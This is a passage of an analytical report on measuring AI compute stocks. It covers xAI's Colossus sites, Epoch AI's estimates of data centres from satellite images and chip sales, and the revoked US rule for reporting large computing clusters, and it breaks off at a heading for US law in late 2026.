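Nearly all of this evidence exists because gas turbines pollute the air. Permit applications gave the number of turbines, and the dispute over permits gave SELC a reason to pay for photographs. If the grid had been able to supply the whole load from the start, there might have been no turbines to photograph. Construction law provided a little more evidence. ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* reports that in October 2026 Mississippi alleged that work at three sites had begun before the company had the required stormwater permit. None of these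 procedures required xAI to state how many chips it had.

### How large is Colossus 2?

Musk announced in January 2026 that Colossus 2 was running at 1 GW, with about 550,000 GB200 and GB300 chips. Satellite images showed enough cooling equipment for only 350 MW, according to ServerNews. At 2.2 kW per chip, the figure for IREN's Prince George building, 350 MW would support about 160,000 chips. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as saying that its own cooling model could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, but even twice 350 MW is well short of 1 GW.

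Since its stock market listing in June, SpaceX has published a capacity figure each quarter, which SiliconANGLE (2026) reported for the second quarter and Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3* for the third. These figures cover the whole company, so they are hard to compare with estimates for one site:

| Date in 2026 | Size | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | about 1.0 GW | Colossus 1 and 2 together | SpaceX |
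| Mid-year | 1.4 GW | All SpaceX's computing capacity | SiliconANGLE |
| 30 September | 1.7 GW | All SpaceX's computing capacity | Gulf News |
| Autumn | 946 MW of IT power; 1,112,000 H100e | Colossus 2 | Epoch AI |

The September and autumn figures are compatible if SpaceX counts total power, including cooling and other overheads. Colossus 1 accounts for about 0.3 GW, which leaves 1.4 GW for everything else. Epoch AI's 946 MW of IT power comes to about 1.3 GW with overheads included. Epoch AI's late-November estimate of 1,475,000 H100e is 363,000 higher than the one in the table, an increase larger than all of Colossus 1.

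By the end of the year, Musk expects Colossus 2 to have about 1.2 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the GB200 and GB300. At 2.5 H100e each, they would amount to 3 million H100e, about twice Epoch AI's late-November estimate. About 420,000 of the chips are to go into two more sites in Southaven. At one, a former training ground for police and firefighters, xAI is constructing new buildings. At the other, it is converting a warehouse that once stored Spam.

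A count also depends on where one site ends. SpaceX's prospectus uses the name Colossus II for data centres in both Memphis and Southaven. According to Hardiman's *Environmental groups say xAI violating federal law with turbines*, the first two Memphis buildings are eight miles (about 13 km) apart. Epoch AI generally counts buildings as one data centre only if they are less than 10 km apart, so it lists Colossus 1 and 2 separately. A threshold applied to each address might divide Colossus 2 into five smaller stocks.

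### Power that the utility does not supply

Utility figures don't include power generated on site. On-site generation is still only planned at Pecos, but it was already running at Colossus 1 in April 2025, when SELC photographed 35 turbines that could generate nearly three times as much power as the site's 150 MW grid connection.

The gap at Colossus 2 was larger. The site opened in January 2026, but TVA did not announce its grid connection until around the start of December. For more than ten months, utility records could therefore have missed most of the electricity used by what became the world's largest known AI data centre by compute. State totals would also have been misleading, because the company burned gas in Mississippi to generate electricity it used in Tennessee.

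The new connection could cause the opposite error. Musk says it will provide almost a gigawatt of additional power, a figure TVA has not confirmed. Some of that power may replace the temporary turbines and some may supply new buildings. If the company switches existing chips from gas to the grid, TVA's sales will rise even though the compute stock has not changed.

Turbine capacity is a poor substitute for utility data, since owners install spare turbines and add capacity for buildings that have not opened yet. In mid-2026 SpaceX reported 1.4 GW of computing capacity, of which Colossus 1 accounted for about 0.3 GW. That leaves about 1.1 GW for Colossus 2, but the turbines at Southaven could generate 1.775 GW. Anyone who treated the turbines' capacity as the data centre's load would have overestimated that load by about 60%.

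This problem will probably spread. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) identified 177 GW of planned gas generation dedicated to data centres in the United States. Developers may never build much of it, but even a tenth of it would exceed the 15.1 GW of IT power at the 96 sites on Epoch AI's autumn list.

### Who owns and uses the chips

At first xAI owned the chips at Colossus 1 and used them itself, mainly to train its chatbot, Grok. When SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, the chips came under a new parent company but stayed where they were. In May Anthropic, a competitor of xAI, agreed to take all of Colossus 1's capacity, more than 300 MW and roughly 220,000 chips, according to The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure*. By then xAI was training the next Grok at Colossus 2.

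The mix of chips may explain the change. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that connection delays and mismatched chips had made it hard to link Colossus 1 to the company's other data centres. xAI had added three types of chip in less than two years, so a total of 230,000 chips would not have revealed the problem.

Anthropic's contract covers both Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, although news reports described it as a lease of Colossus 1. According to the SpaceX filing that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic gets capacity "across COLOSSUS and COLOSSUS II" for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. The published price isn't broken down by site. If it were for Colossus 1 alone, it would be about $50 million per megawatt per year, five times what Microsoft pays IREN. Anthropic may be paying extra for chips that were available immediately, or it may also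 be using a large part of Colossus 2.

Anthropic's filing gives the contract a maximum value of $84.5 billion, according to IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), while SpaceX's monthly price implies a total of about $45 billion. Either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, so the main user of Colossus 1 could change again between two annual returns.

SpaceX now has outside customers besides Anthropic. Google agreed to pay it $920 million a month from October 2026, according to Bavto (2026). Sriram (2026), in *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*, also names Reflection AI, another model developer. SpaceX now earns most of its AI revenue by renting out computing power, though it still trains Grok at Colossus 2. It discloses some of the users but not how many chips each has at each site. Its second-quarter accounts don't name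 a customer that paid about $1.52 billion, which The Decoder says was probably Anthropic.

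## Epoch AI's estimates from satellite images, permits and chip sales

Epoch AI's figures for Colossus 2 come from a database of AI data centres that the group launched in November 2025 as the Frontier Data Centers Hub. No company has to report to it. The researchers find the sites, work out how much electricity the computers there could draw, and convert the result into H100e. Epoch AI defines an entry as one building or several neighbouring ones that run AI hardware and share a chip owner or an operator. The database had 99 entries in late November 2026. Sites of any size can be included, though the group gives priority to the largest.

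Epoch AI's second count tracks chip owners and uses sales data instead of data on buildings. It accounts for much more of the world's compute but doesn't show where the chips are.

### Finding a site and reading it from above

Epoch AI's search for a data centre usually starts with a company announcement, a news story, a social media post or someone else's database, which sometimes gives only a rough location. When Epoch AI learned that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, it looked through satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land, found large buildings there and matched them to an Amazon site it already knew in Indiana. A search can also turn up other companies' sites, as when Epoch AI looked for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, and found sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

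Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or a factory. Cooling units, which look like boxes with fans on top, stand around the building or on its roof. Backup diesel generators form a row along its side. A substation connects the site to the grid. In the United States the substation usually looks like a grey slab with boxes and cables on it, while in China it often has its own building. Free images from the European satellite Sentinel-2 are detailed enough to show when land was cleared and roofs were completed. To count the fans on a cooling unit, the researchers need pixels of 30 cm or less, so they buy sharper images and sometimes use video or thermal footage from drones.

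Permits add details that satellite images can't show. An air permit for backup generators gives their number and size, and their total capacity often matches the site's peak demand. Generator capacity is becoming a less reliable guide to demand, because the owners of the largest AI sites increasingly install much less backup than the whole site needs. Permit applications may also contain blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. But local governments differ in what they put online, and some sites have no permit documents there.

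Companies sometimes disclose the hardware at a site. For instance, Crusoe's impact report for 2024 included the power capacity and number of GPUs at Stargate Abilene. Such figures are scarce, so Epoch AI has to calculate them for most sites.

### From cooling towers to chips

The first model turns cooling equipment into IT power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

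Epoch AI derived the cooling capacity per unit from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which show how capacity varies with features such as the number and diameter of the fans. The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies, which the cooling system must also remove. Multiplying IT power by the peak PUE then gives the site's total power.

Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, provides the best-documented test. An aerial image of one building shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and from these the model calculates a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit gives the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. Engineers conventionally allow 3 gallons per minute for each "ton" of cooling, and one cooling-tower ton is 4,396 watts:

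144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%, but they are for cooling capacity, not IT power. The overhead for a Google site should be no more than about 1.2, so the formula would give at least 175 MW of IT power for the building. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) lists only 79 MW for each building on the site. A large amount of spare cooling could explain the gap. The match is good evidence that researchers can measure cooling equipment from an image, but much weaker evidence of how many computers it serves.

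The second model turns IT power into chips:

Chip quantity = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking inside each server. IT overhead covers the rest of the computing equipment and is set at 1.14. For servers without Nvidia chips, Epoch AI uses a combined factor of 1.74. If it doesn't know which chip a site uses, it assumes the types the owner was buying about three months before the site opened.

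For Omaha's third building, suppose that all the chips are TPU v7s, the newest type on the site's list. Another TPU v7 site, at Lake Mariner in New York state, has 125,600 of them on 210 MW in Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, which implies a chip power of about 0.96 kilowatts. The third building would then hold:

79,000 kW ÷ (0.96 kW × 1.74) = about 47,300 chips

A TPU v7 performs about 2.3 times as many eight-bit operations per second as an H100, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, so:

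47,300 × 2.3 = about 109,000 H100e

Epoch AI's own total for the site rose by 111,000 H100e when it added this building, so it evidently made much the same assumption. The other buildings have the same IT power but very different amounts of compute:

| Omaha building | Opening | IT power (MW) | Compute added (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 | 48,000 |
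| 3 | June 2026 | 79 | 111,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 79 | 304,000 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 79 | 401,000 |

The fifth building would have ten times the compute of the first on the same power, only because Google should have better chips by then. The opening dates are also inferences. Epoch AI put the third building's opening at 30 June because an image from mid-May showed little work left.

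When a company publishes its number of chips, Epoch AI can reverse the calculation and estimate power by multiplying the number of chips by the server power per chip and by 1.14. Epoch AI trusts this version more, but Nvidia's product names are easy to misread. A GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 GPUs, yet "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually means 50,000 GPUs in industry usage. Reading it as 50,000 superchips would double the estimated stock.

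### How far out the estimates can be

The cooling model could be off by a factor of two because a cooling unit's real capacity depends on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. At the two sites where it obtained the true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exact. At others, the model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of a reference value, such as IT power estimated from a known number of chips.

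Those percentages probably make the model look more accurate than it is. Some of the reference values are themselves estimates, and Epoch AI tuned the model after seeing the comparisons. The largest error was bigger before that tuning. More cautiously, Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If it estimates that a site uses 100 MW, that range is 71 to 140 MW, and there is a one in five chance that the true value is outside it. The range doesn't account for mistakes about the type of chip, which would add further error.

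Several kinds of evidence can narrow the range. For Stargate Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates of total power per building, some from reported figures and some from its own models. They ran from 139 to 190 MW, and it settled on 147 MW.

The worst published error came from misidentifying cooling equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook the coolers for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistically high for a building of that size. They later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers. The same mistake at a smaller building could produce a plausible estimate that nobody questions.

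Epoch AI's cooling model does not work for standard Amazon buildings because they have no obvious fans on the outside, even though each can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power per rack. For now, it has to estimate the capacity of these buildings from other evidence.

### What 46% coverage means

Epoch AI's earlier database listed more than 500 GPU clusters and relied mainly on news articles, research papers and company announcements. In March 2025 it covered an estimated 10–20% of the total performance of the world's GPU clusters. The newer Frontier Data Centers Hub began with 13 American sites, which had about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100e delivered by then, or around 15%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated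 that the hub covered 46% of the world total, with a 90% chance that the true share was between 30% and 79%.

The sites missing from the database would hold about a quarter as much compute as the sites in it at the upper end of that range, and more than twice as much at the lower end. With a range that wide, the increase from 44% in September to 46% in December means very little.

The interval is wide because both totals in the fraction are uncertain. The world total comes from chip sales, and the listed total is the sum of 99 separate site estimates. If the errors at those sites were independent, most of them would cancel out in the sum. Much of the width therefore probably comes from the world total and from mistakes that affect many sites at once, such as a wrong assumption about how soon companies install a new chip.

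Epoch AI concentrates on large sites, so much of the missing 54% could be in many small ones that nobody has tried to conceal.

### Counting by owner

To estimate who owns AI chips, Epoch AI first divides the chip designers' revenue by estimated prices to get the number of chips sold. Nvidia's chips are the hardest to assign to owners because the company has so many customers. Nvidia has repeatedly told investors that its four or five largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to help divide that half among them. The estimated shares of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for 2024 are 21% for Microsoft, 11% for Meta and 8% each for Amazon and Google.

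Epoch AI then compares the result with each company's capital spending. If Meta's share had stayed at 11% in 2025, Meta would have spent a shrinking part of its budget on Nvidia chips. That seemed wrong while Meta was spending heavily on AI, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13%. Chips that companies design for themselves are easier to assign. Epoch AI assigns TPUs to Google, Trainium chips to Amazon and all of Huawei's chips to Chinese customers as a group, although Google's supplier Broadcom now plans to sell TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic.

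*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) used a version of this count in which 15.7 million (78%) of 20.2 million chips had a named owner. The units are labelled chips, but the total matches Epoch AI's figure in H100e. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million belonged to Chinese companies collectively and 3.36 million to other owners. The paper matched only 15% of the total to a known site because it used the database as it stood at launch. The same comparison today would use 46%. The ownership shares are older than the 46% figure. They describe the end of 2025, as does Epoch AI's 71% share for the five largest cloud companies, which was up from 63% in early 2024.

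Epoch AI counts chips by owner using company accounts, so the count doesn't show where the chips are. A company like Microsoft has data centres in many places, and American cloud companies commonly build abroad. Epoch AI doesn't try to establish even which country the chips are in. Nvidia also records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a server manufacturer, and the chips may not be running in a data centre until months later. Joint ventures make ownership harder to determine, and Epoch AI assigns chips to the company it thinks controls them, whatever the legal arrangement.

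The chips most likely to be in a converted mine are among those that the owner count is worst at tracing, because they belong to neoclouds, which the count includes in its "other" category. CoreWeave, which Epoch AI thinks probably owned more compute than xAI at the end of 2025, owns the chips in Core Scientific's former mines, and IREN owns those at Childress.

The two counts aren't fully independent, either. Epoch AI takes xAI's holdings from its site estimates and uses its analysis of Amazon's data centres to help estimate Amazon's holdings. It also uses the ownership data to guess which chips are in a building. To avoid circular reasoning, it uses only the ownership data that doesn't depend on its site estimates, but an error in the sales figures could still affect both counts.

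### The method at converted and mixed sites

Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Denton TX* (2026) estimates that the former mine at Denton, Texas, had 262 MW of IT power and 253,000 H100e in July 2026. Its IT power was 8 MW in May 2025, 67 MW at the end of that year and 131 MW in March 2026. The estimate is based on images and company disclosures and doesn't use the cooling model. Most of the power figures come from Core Scientific's statements to investors, and the images mainly confirmed how far construction had got.

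For the next addition at Denton, Core Scientific plans to spend $110 million fitting out an existing building of about 27,700 square feet as a data hall. Epoch AI expects this to add 20 MW and 19,000 H100e by the end of May 2027. It found the plan in the same Texas registry that recorded the original conversion.

Epoch AI's estimate for Core Scientific's smaller former mine in Marble, North Carolina, relied more on the company's statements than on satellite images. An image from 17 April 2026 showed the main hall and its utility yard substantially complete, but *CoreWeave Marble NC* (2026) kept the estimate at 36 MW because Core Scientific had published nothing new. On 6 May the company said it had handed over the whole site, and Epoch AI raised the estimate to 65 MW and 79,000 H100e. If the owner had been a private company that published nothing, the estimate might have stayed at 36 MW,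 or the site might never have had an entry.

Marble also allows a rough check of the chip model. In March the site had about 15,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell GPUs, which would equal 37,500 H100e at 2.5 H100e each. Epoch AI's estimate for that date was 43,000 H100e, or 15% more.

At Lake Mariner, a mixed site on the grounds of a former coal plant, the operator TeraWulf had 245 MW of bitcoin mining and only 22.5 MW for AI and similar work at the end of September 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* (2026). Counting the whole load as AI would have overestimated the AI load by a factor of 12. Epoch AI could avoid this error because TeraWulf put its AI hardware in separate buildings with their own coolers.

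Even so, the reported size of the stock depended on what the entry included. In July 2026 the Lake Mariner entry listed 100 MW and 130,000 H100e, with Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 as users. In August Epoch AI's *Anthropic Lake Mariner* (2026) listed 42 MW and 59,000 H100e, and the chip owner had changed from Fluidstack to AI XPV Platform. The figures fell because the new entry excluded the buildings that TeraWulf leases to a G42 subsidiary, and no chips had left the site.

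On 31 October the estimate for Lake Mariner jumped to 210 MW and 293,000 H100e, exactly the figures that the August page had projected for that date. Epoch AI generates its list of changes automatically from the database, so readers can't tell from the list whether the increase reflects a new observation or only the earlier projection taking effect.

Epoch AI's estimates of computing power can depend more on its guesses about chips than on its guesses about electrical power. On 6 November 2026 it cut its estimate for Huawei's data centre at Wuhu from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, while its power estimate barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW. It had assumed that all the chips were of one Huawei type and now listed four types, including 83,600 of Nvidia's weaker H20s. A week earlier it had named Meta as the "speculative" chip owner at a Cedar Rapids site belonging to the data-centre company QTS, and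 had cut the site's projected compute from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100e as the expected chips changed. A wrong guess about the tenant of a colocation building can lead to a wrong guess about the chips, because knowing the landlord helps little in identifying the hardware.

Epoch AI's database is also limited by its choice of sites, which are mostly data centres that became operational in 2024 or later. Denton and Marble qualify because their AI halls are new, even though the mines are older. If the owner of an ordinary data centre from 2015 replaces its servers with GPUs one room at a time, it has no clear opening date as an AI data centre and may need no new building. Sites under 100 MW, such as Marble and HIVE's 32 MW building in Boden, are also harder to find and could add up to a good deal of compute.

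Epoch AI often has to guess who uses a data centre. It lists OpenAI as the "likely" user at Denton, based on a press report, and as a "speculative" user at Marble. Without evidence of who the user is, it isn't safe to assume it is a leading AI developer, because the five best-resourced developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

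### A second guide to the same pictures

*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a guide from the Federation of American Scientists (a US policy research organisation), gives more detail than Epoch AI on how to read the images but leaves the power calculations to Epoch AI. Its author had worked on Epoch AI's database, so the guide is not an independent test of the method. Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that the number of chips, their type and their power are hard to extract from satellite images. In response, the guide largely accepts this about the chips but argues that images are still useful for checking construction and making broad estimates of capacity.

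Its main example is a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The developer, Khazna, announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", as the guide acknowledges. But it had also promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, and by April it was giving December 2026 as the date for the first phase.

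Ajman is a reason for caution about the megawatt figures for Denton and Marble, which Epoch AI took from company statements. Core Scientific was reporting to investors, who can sue over false statements, so its figures deserve more trust than a press release. Similar claims from the private owner of a converted cryptocurrency mine would need checking against satellite images, which might not be enough to confirm or refute them.

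The guide describes satellite images as poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, a more pessimistic view than Epoch AI's. Epoch AI found Amazon's buildings in Mississippi this way, though it already knew the county. The guide covers only sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings and lack the usual features. It reports that Epoch AI's cooling calculations gave a range of 200 to 500 MW for Colossus, a converted factory with plenty of visible equipment. The published capacity of 300 MW falls within that range, but the upper limit is two-thirds higher.

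The guide suggests looking at pictures taken before a building's roof goes on, which may show where the rows of racks will stand and so would help in estimating the number of chips. This works only for new buildings, because a converted factory or mining hall already has its roof. The guide also recommends research into thermal images, now that a commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can take them at a resolution of 3.5 metres. These might show whether a hall is running, but they would not distinguish mining from AI computing at a mixed site, because mining machines and AI chips both turn almost all their electricity into heat.

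## The US rule for reporting computing clusters, 2023 to 2025

A government can require owners to supply the figures that Epoch AI has to estimate. The United States began to do so in October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. The order required the Commerce Department to make holders of large computing clusters report them. The department ran one survey and proposed a permanent rule, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule was final.

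### What the order required

The order (Federal Register, 2023) gave Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies, individuals and other organisations that "acquire, develop, or possess" a potential large-scale cluster. They had to report the cluster's existence, location and "total computing power", meaning operations per second, not megawatts. Commerce was to impose this duty under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence.

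Until Commerce wrote its own definition, a cluster had to meet three conditions. Its machines had to be "physically co-located in a single datacenter" and "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s", so two machines could belong to the same cluster if both were connected to a third. The cluster also needed a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second "for training AI".

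The clause left unclear whether a landlord "possesses" a tenant's cluster. At Marble, the former bitcoin mine in North Carolina, CoreWeave owns the chips and Core Scientific runs the building. Both companies might have reported the cluster, or each might have left it to the other. A company that only rented computing time there would probably have had nothing to report under this clause.

### How much hardware makes 10^20 operations per second

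With the H100's eight-bit peak, the threshold works out as:

10^20 ÷ (1.979 × 10^15) = about 50,500 H100s

The order did not specify a number format. The H100 is half as fast with sixteen-bit numbers as with eight-bit ones, so at sixteen bits the threshold would be about 101,000 chips. The order also didn't rule out counting sparsity, a shortcut that doubles the speed on Nvidia's data sheet. With sparsity, about 25,300 chips would have reached the threshold at eight bits. The 100,000 H100s that xAI installed in Memphis in 2024 had about twice the threshold capacity at eight bits, but were 1% below it at sixteen.

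The electrical power needed to reach a given number of operations per second depends on the chip. The table uses the power per H100 at Microsoft's SAT14 site and the power per GB300 at IREN's Prince George building, and counts a GB300 as 2.5 H100e. The four-bit row is based on Hardwareluxx's *Meta Prometheus*, which puts the peak of a 72-chip GB300 rack at more than 10^18 operations per second.

| Chip | Number format | Chips needed | IT power (MW) |
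|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Sixteen-bit | 101,000 | 148 |
| H100 | Eight-bit | 50,500 | 74 |
| GB300 | Sixteen-bit | 40,400 | 90 |
| GB300 | Eight-bit | 20,200 | 45 |
| GB300 | Four-bit | 7,200 | 16 |

At eight bits, a single change of chip reduces the smallest building that crosses the threshold from 74 MW to 45 MW. An owner could dispute the four-bit row, since the order counted capacity "for training AI" and developers have mostly trained in formats with more bits. But even the eight-bit figure will keep falling. If Google's fifth building in Omaha reaches the density that Epoch AI projects for 2028, 10 MW of such hardware would cross the threshold.

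With 79,000 H100e, the converted mine at Marble would already exceed a threshold that only the leading sites once met. The order required Commerce to update the definition regularly, which could have kept the threshold limited to leading sites.

### The survey and the 2024 proposal

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs US export controls, sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline. It went to companies that BIS had identified as developing, or planning to develop, the most capable models. *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, describes the respondents as major AI developers and compute providers. A company converting a mine for someone else's chips would probably not have received the survey. BIS treats survey answers as confidential business information.

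In September 2024 BIS proposed a standing rule to replace the one-off survey (Federal Register, 2024). The proposed definition dropped the reference to a single data centre, raised the minimum network speed to 300 Gbit/s, kept the threshold of 10^20 operations per second and excluded sparsity. It also specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, but it still left the number format open.

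Companies would have had to notify BIS each quarter of any qualifying cluster or training run planned for the following six months, with notices due on the 15th of January, April, July and October. BIS would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. The duty would have covered American companies, including their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States.

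The six-month look-ahead would have helped with a fast conversion like the one in Memphis. If the rule had been in force and xAI had settled its plans by 15 April 2024, BIS would have known about them before the local chamber of commerce announced the project in June. Otherwise the notice would have been due on 15 July, about seven weeks before Musk announced the 100,000 chips. The detailed answers might not have arrived until the second half of August.

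The draft was weaker at tracking a site after the first report. It covered the events of "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster, so a company with no new event to report could confirm this for seven quarters and then stop, even if the cluster was still running. Under the explanatory text, however, companies would be expected to update earlier information for as long as they met the criteria. It was also unclear whether a change of tenant counted as an event. When Anthropic took over the capacity of Colossus 1 in 2026, the chips' owner and location stayed the same, so the draft would have required a new notice only if renting counted as possession.

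The draft also required BIS's questions to cover the development of models, the custody of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), safety tests, and other matters of safety or national security. It did not list the location and size of clusters, which the order had expressly required, but BIS could still have asked about them.

### Three holdings under the two definitions

Suppose that a cloud company opens a new campus with 120,000 H100e on one fast network. Another company has converted a bitcoin mine and installed 8,000 GB300s, worth 20,000 H100e, which need about 18 MW of IT power. A third owns five mines just like it. At eight-bit precision the two definitions give these results:

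| Holding | Operations per second | 2023 order | 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| New campus, 120,000 H100e | 2.4 × 10^20 | Report | Report |
| One converted mine, 20,000 H100e | 0.4 × 10^20 | No report | No report |
| Five such mines, no fast links | 2.0 × 10^20 in total | No report | No report |
| Five such mines, fast links | 2.0 × 10^20 in total | No report | Probably report |

The owner of five mines has twice the threshold in total but reports nothing under the order, because each mine is a separate data centre at 40% of the threshold. If the owner moved all 40,000 chips into one building, the whole stock would become reportable.

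Under the proposal, the result depends on the network. The last entry is uncertain because the draft used the phrase "data center networking", which Commerce might not have applied to long-distance fibre between sites. The result also depends on the number format, since in sixteen-bit operations the five linked mines total 0.99 × 10^20 and again fall below the reporting threshold.

Meta has built something similar to the five linked mines. According to Converge Digest, the company emptied five adjacent data centres, dug new fibre trenches and installed a single cluster of 129,000 H100s across them. The cluster's peak is about 2.6 × 10^20 operations per second. If Meta divided the chips evenly, each building's peak is only about half the order's threshold. The clause did not define "datacenter", so Meta's duty to report would have depended on whether the five buildings counted as one data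 centre or five.

### Training across several sites

The single-site condition made some sense in 2023, because the chips in a large training run constantly exchange results and long distances slow them down. Companies have since begun to spread runs over several sites, mainly because no single place can supply enough power. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a dedicated fibre network that lets two of the company's Fairwater data centres work on the same training job. The sites are roughly 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory*. Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, said that training now needs "not just one datacenter, not two, but multiples of that".

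Exame's *Com nome de titã grego, supercomputador da Meta quer fazer 1 milhão* (2026) reported that Meta trained its Muse Wonder models on Prometheus, a cluster spread across several buildings in Ohio. Some of those buildings were converted, and there Meta had to add liquid cooling beside the racks. This is the clearest case of a leading model trained across both new and converted buildings.

Smaller tests show that training across two sites can be nearly as fast as training at one. Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion parameters at two sites about 1,000 km apart and kept over 96% of the single-site speed. The test used about 3,000 GPUs, which is about 6% of the order's threshold if they were H100s. In July 2026 the networking company DriveNets (2026) announced that it had connected two clusters, 52 miles apart, belonging to the cloud company WhiteFiber. The announcement is a vendor's press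 release, and the validation it describes compared one rack at each site with racks at a single site, so it is weak evidence about a run that uses every chip.

These links are far faster than the draft's minimum of 300 Gbit/s. The WhiteFiber connection carries 111,200 Gbit/s, about 370 times as much, and Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) gives at least 16 million Gbit/s between each pair of regions. Dropping the single-site condition would therefore have brought such clusters into the rule, provided that long-distance fibre counted. It could also have made the rule too broad, because the definition counted machines "transitively". A cloud company with fast links between all its sites might have had one cluster spanning a continent, and a single total for it would give little information about where the chips are.

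Other training methods need only slow links, including one that Google researchers describe in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). In ordinary training, all the chips exchange results after every step. With DiLoCo, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then sends only the changes to a central program, which combines them and returns an update. If the groups exchange changes every 100 steps instead of every step, traffic falls by a factor of 100. The decoupled version also keeps training when one group is slow or fails.

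According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a 12-billion-parameter model trained in this way across four US regions matched one trained at a single site on standard tests. The links ran at 2 to 5 Gbit/s, at most a sixtieth of the speed in the 2024 definition. Four sites of 40,000 H100e each, joined by links like these, would not have been a reportable cluster under either text, but at 40% of their peak they could together perform 10^26 operations in about nine days.

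It is not yet clear that the method works as well at that size. The Google team ran physical experiments on thousands of chips but only simulated millions. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) reports a less favourable result. A small model trained across three different supercomputers reached a perplexity of 34.7, against 28.2 for the same training at one site. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.) The main drawback was the model's lower quality rather than the slow links, since communication took only 6% of the time.

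The order's separate duty to report training runs above 10^26 operations had no single-site condition, so an American developer would have had to report such a run wherever the chips were. Another clause directed Commerce to make US cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. Its provisional test required both 10^26 operations and a cluster in a single data centre, so a foreign customer could have avoided it by splitting a run across several sites.

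### Arguments over the proposal

BIS argued that the government needed to know how many companies were developing advanced models or had the hardware to do so, because arms manufacturers and other defence suppliers would come to depend on such models. It also wanted to know whether the models were reliable, how well companies protected them from theft and what an adversary might do with them. FedScoop's *Commerce proposes new requirements for AI developers, cloud providers* quotes Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, as saying the rule would help the department "keep pace with new developments in AI technology". Most of these reasons support reporting on models, and BIS wrote little about why it needed reports from cluster owners who were not training them.

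The reporting burden looked small. BIS estimated that all respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year on it, and thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. With 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each. Small firms were unlikely to be covered at first, because reaching the cluster threshold would take roughly 20,200 GB300s, which with their equipment would cost about $1.5 billion at the price IREN agreed with Dell. The number of companies covered would have grown as chips improved, unless BIS raised the threshold.

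Companies had reason to worry about later regulation and about the security of the information they reported. In a note to clients, *US Department Of Commerce Issues Proposal To Require Reporting Development Of Advanced* (2024), the law firm Mayer Brown expected the reports to inform later regulation, possibly including licences. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it, although the draft rule had companies send their first notices by email. The Defense Production Act forbids publishing the information unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence, but this does not protect it from theft.

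Critics also objected to using a Korean War production law to supervise AI companies. In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal the order, saying it hindered innovation. That November, the AGORA database of AI laws still listed the BIS proposal as unfinished in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office.

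### US law in late 2026

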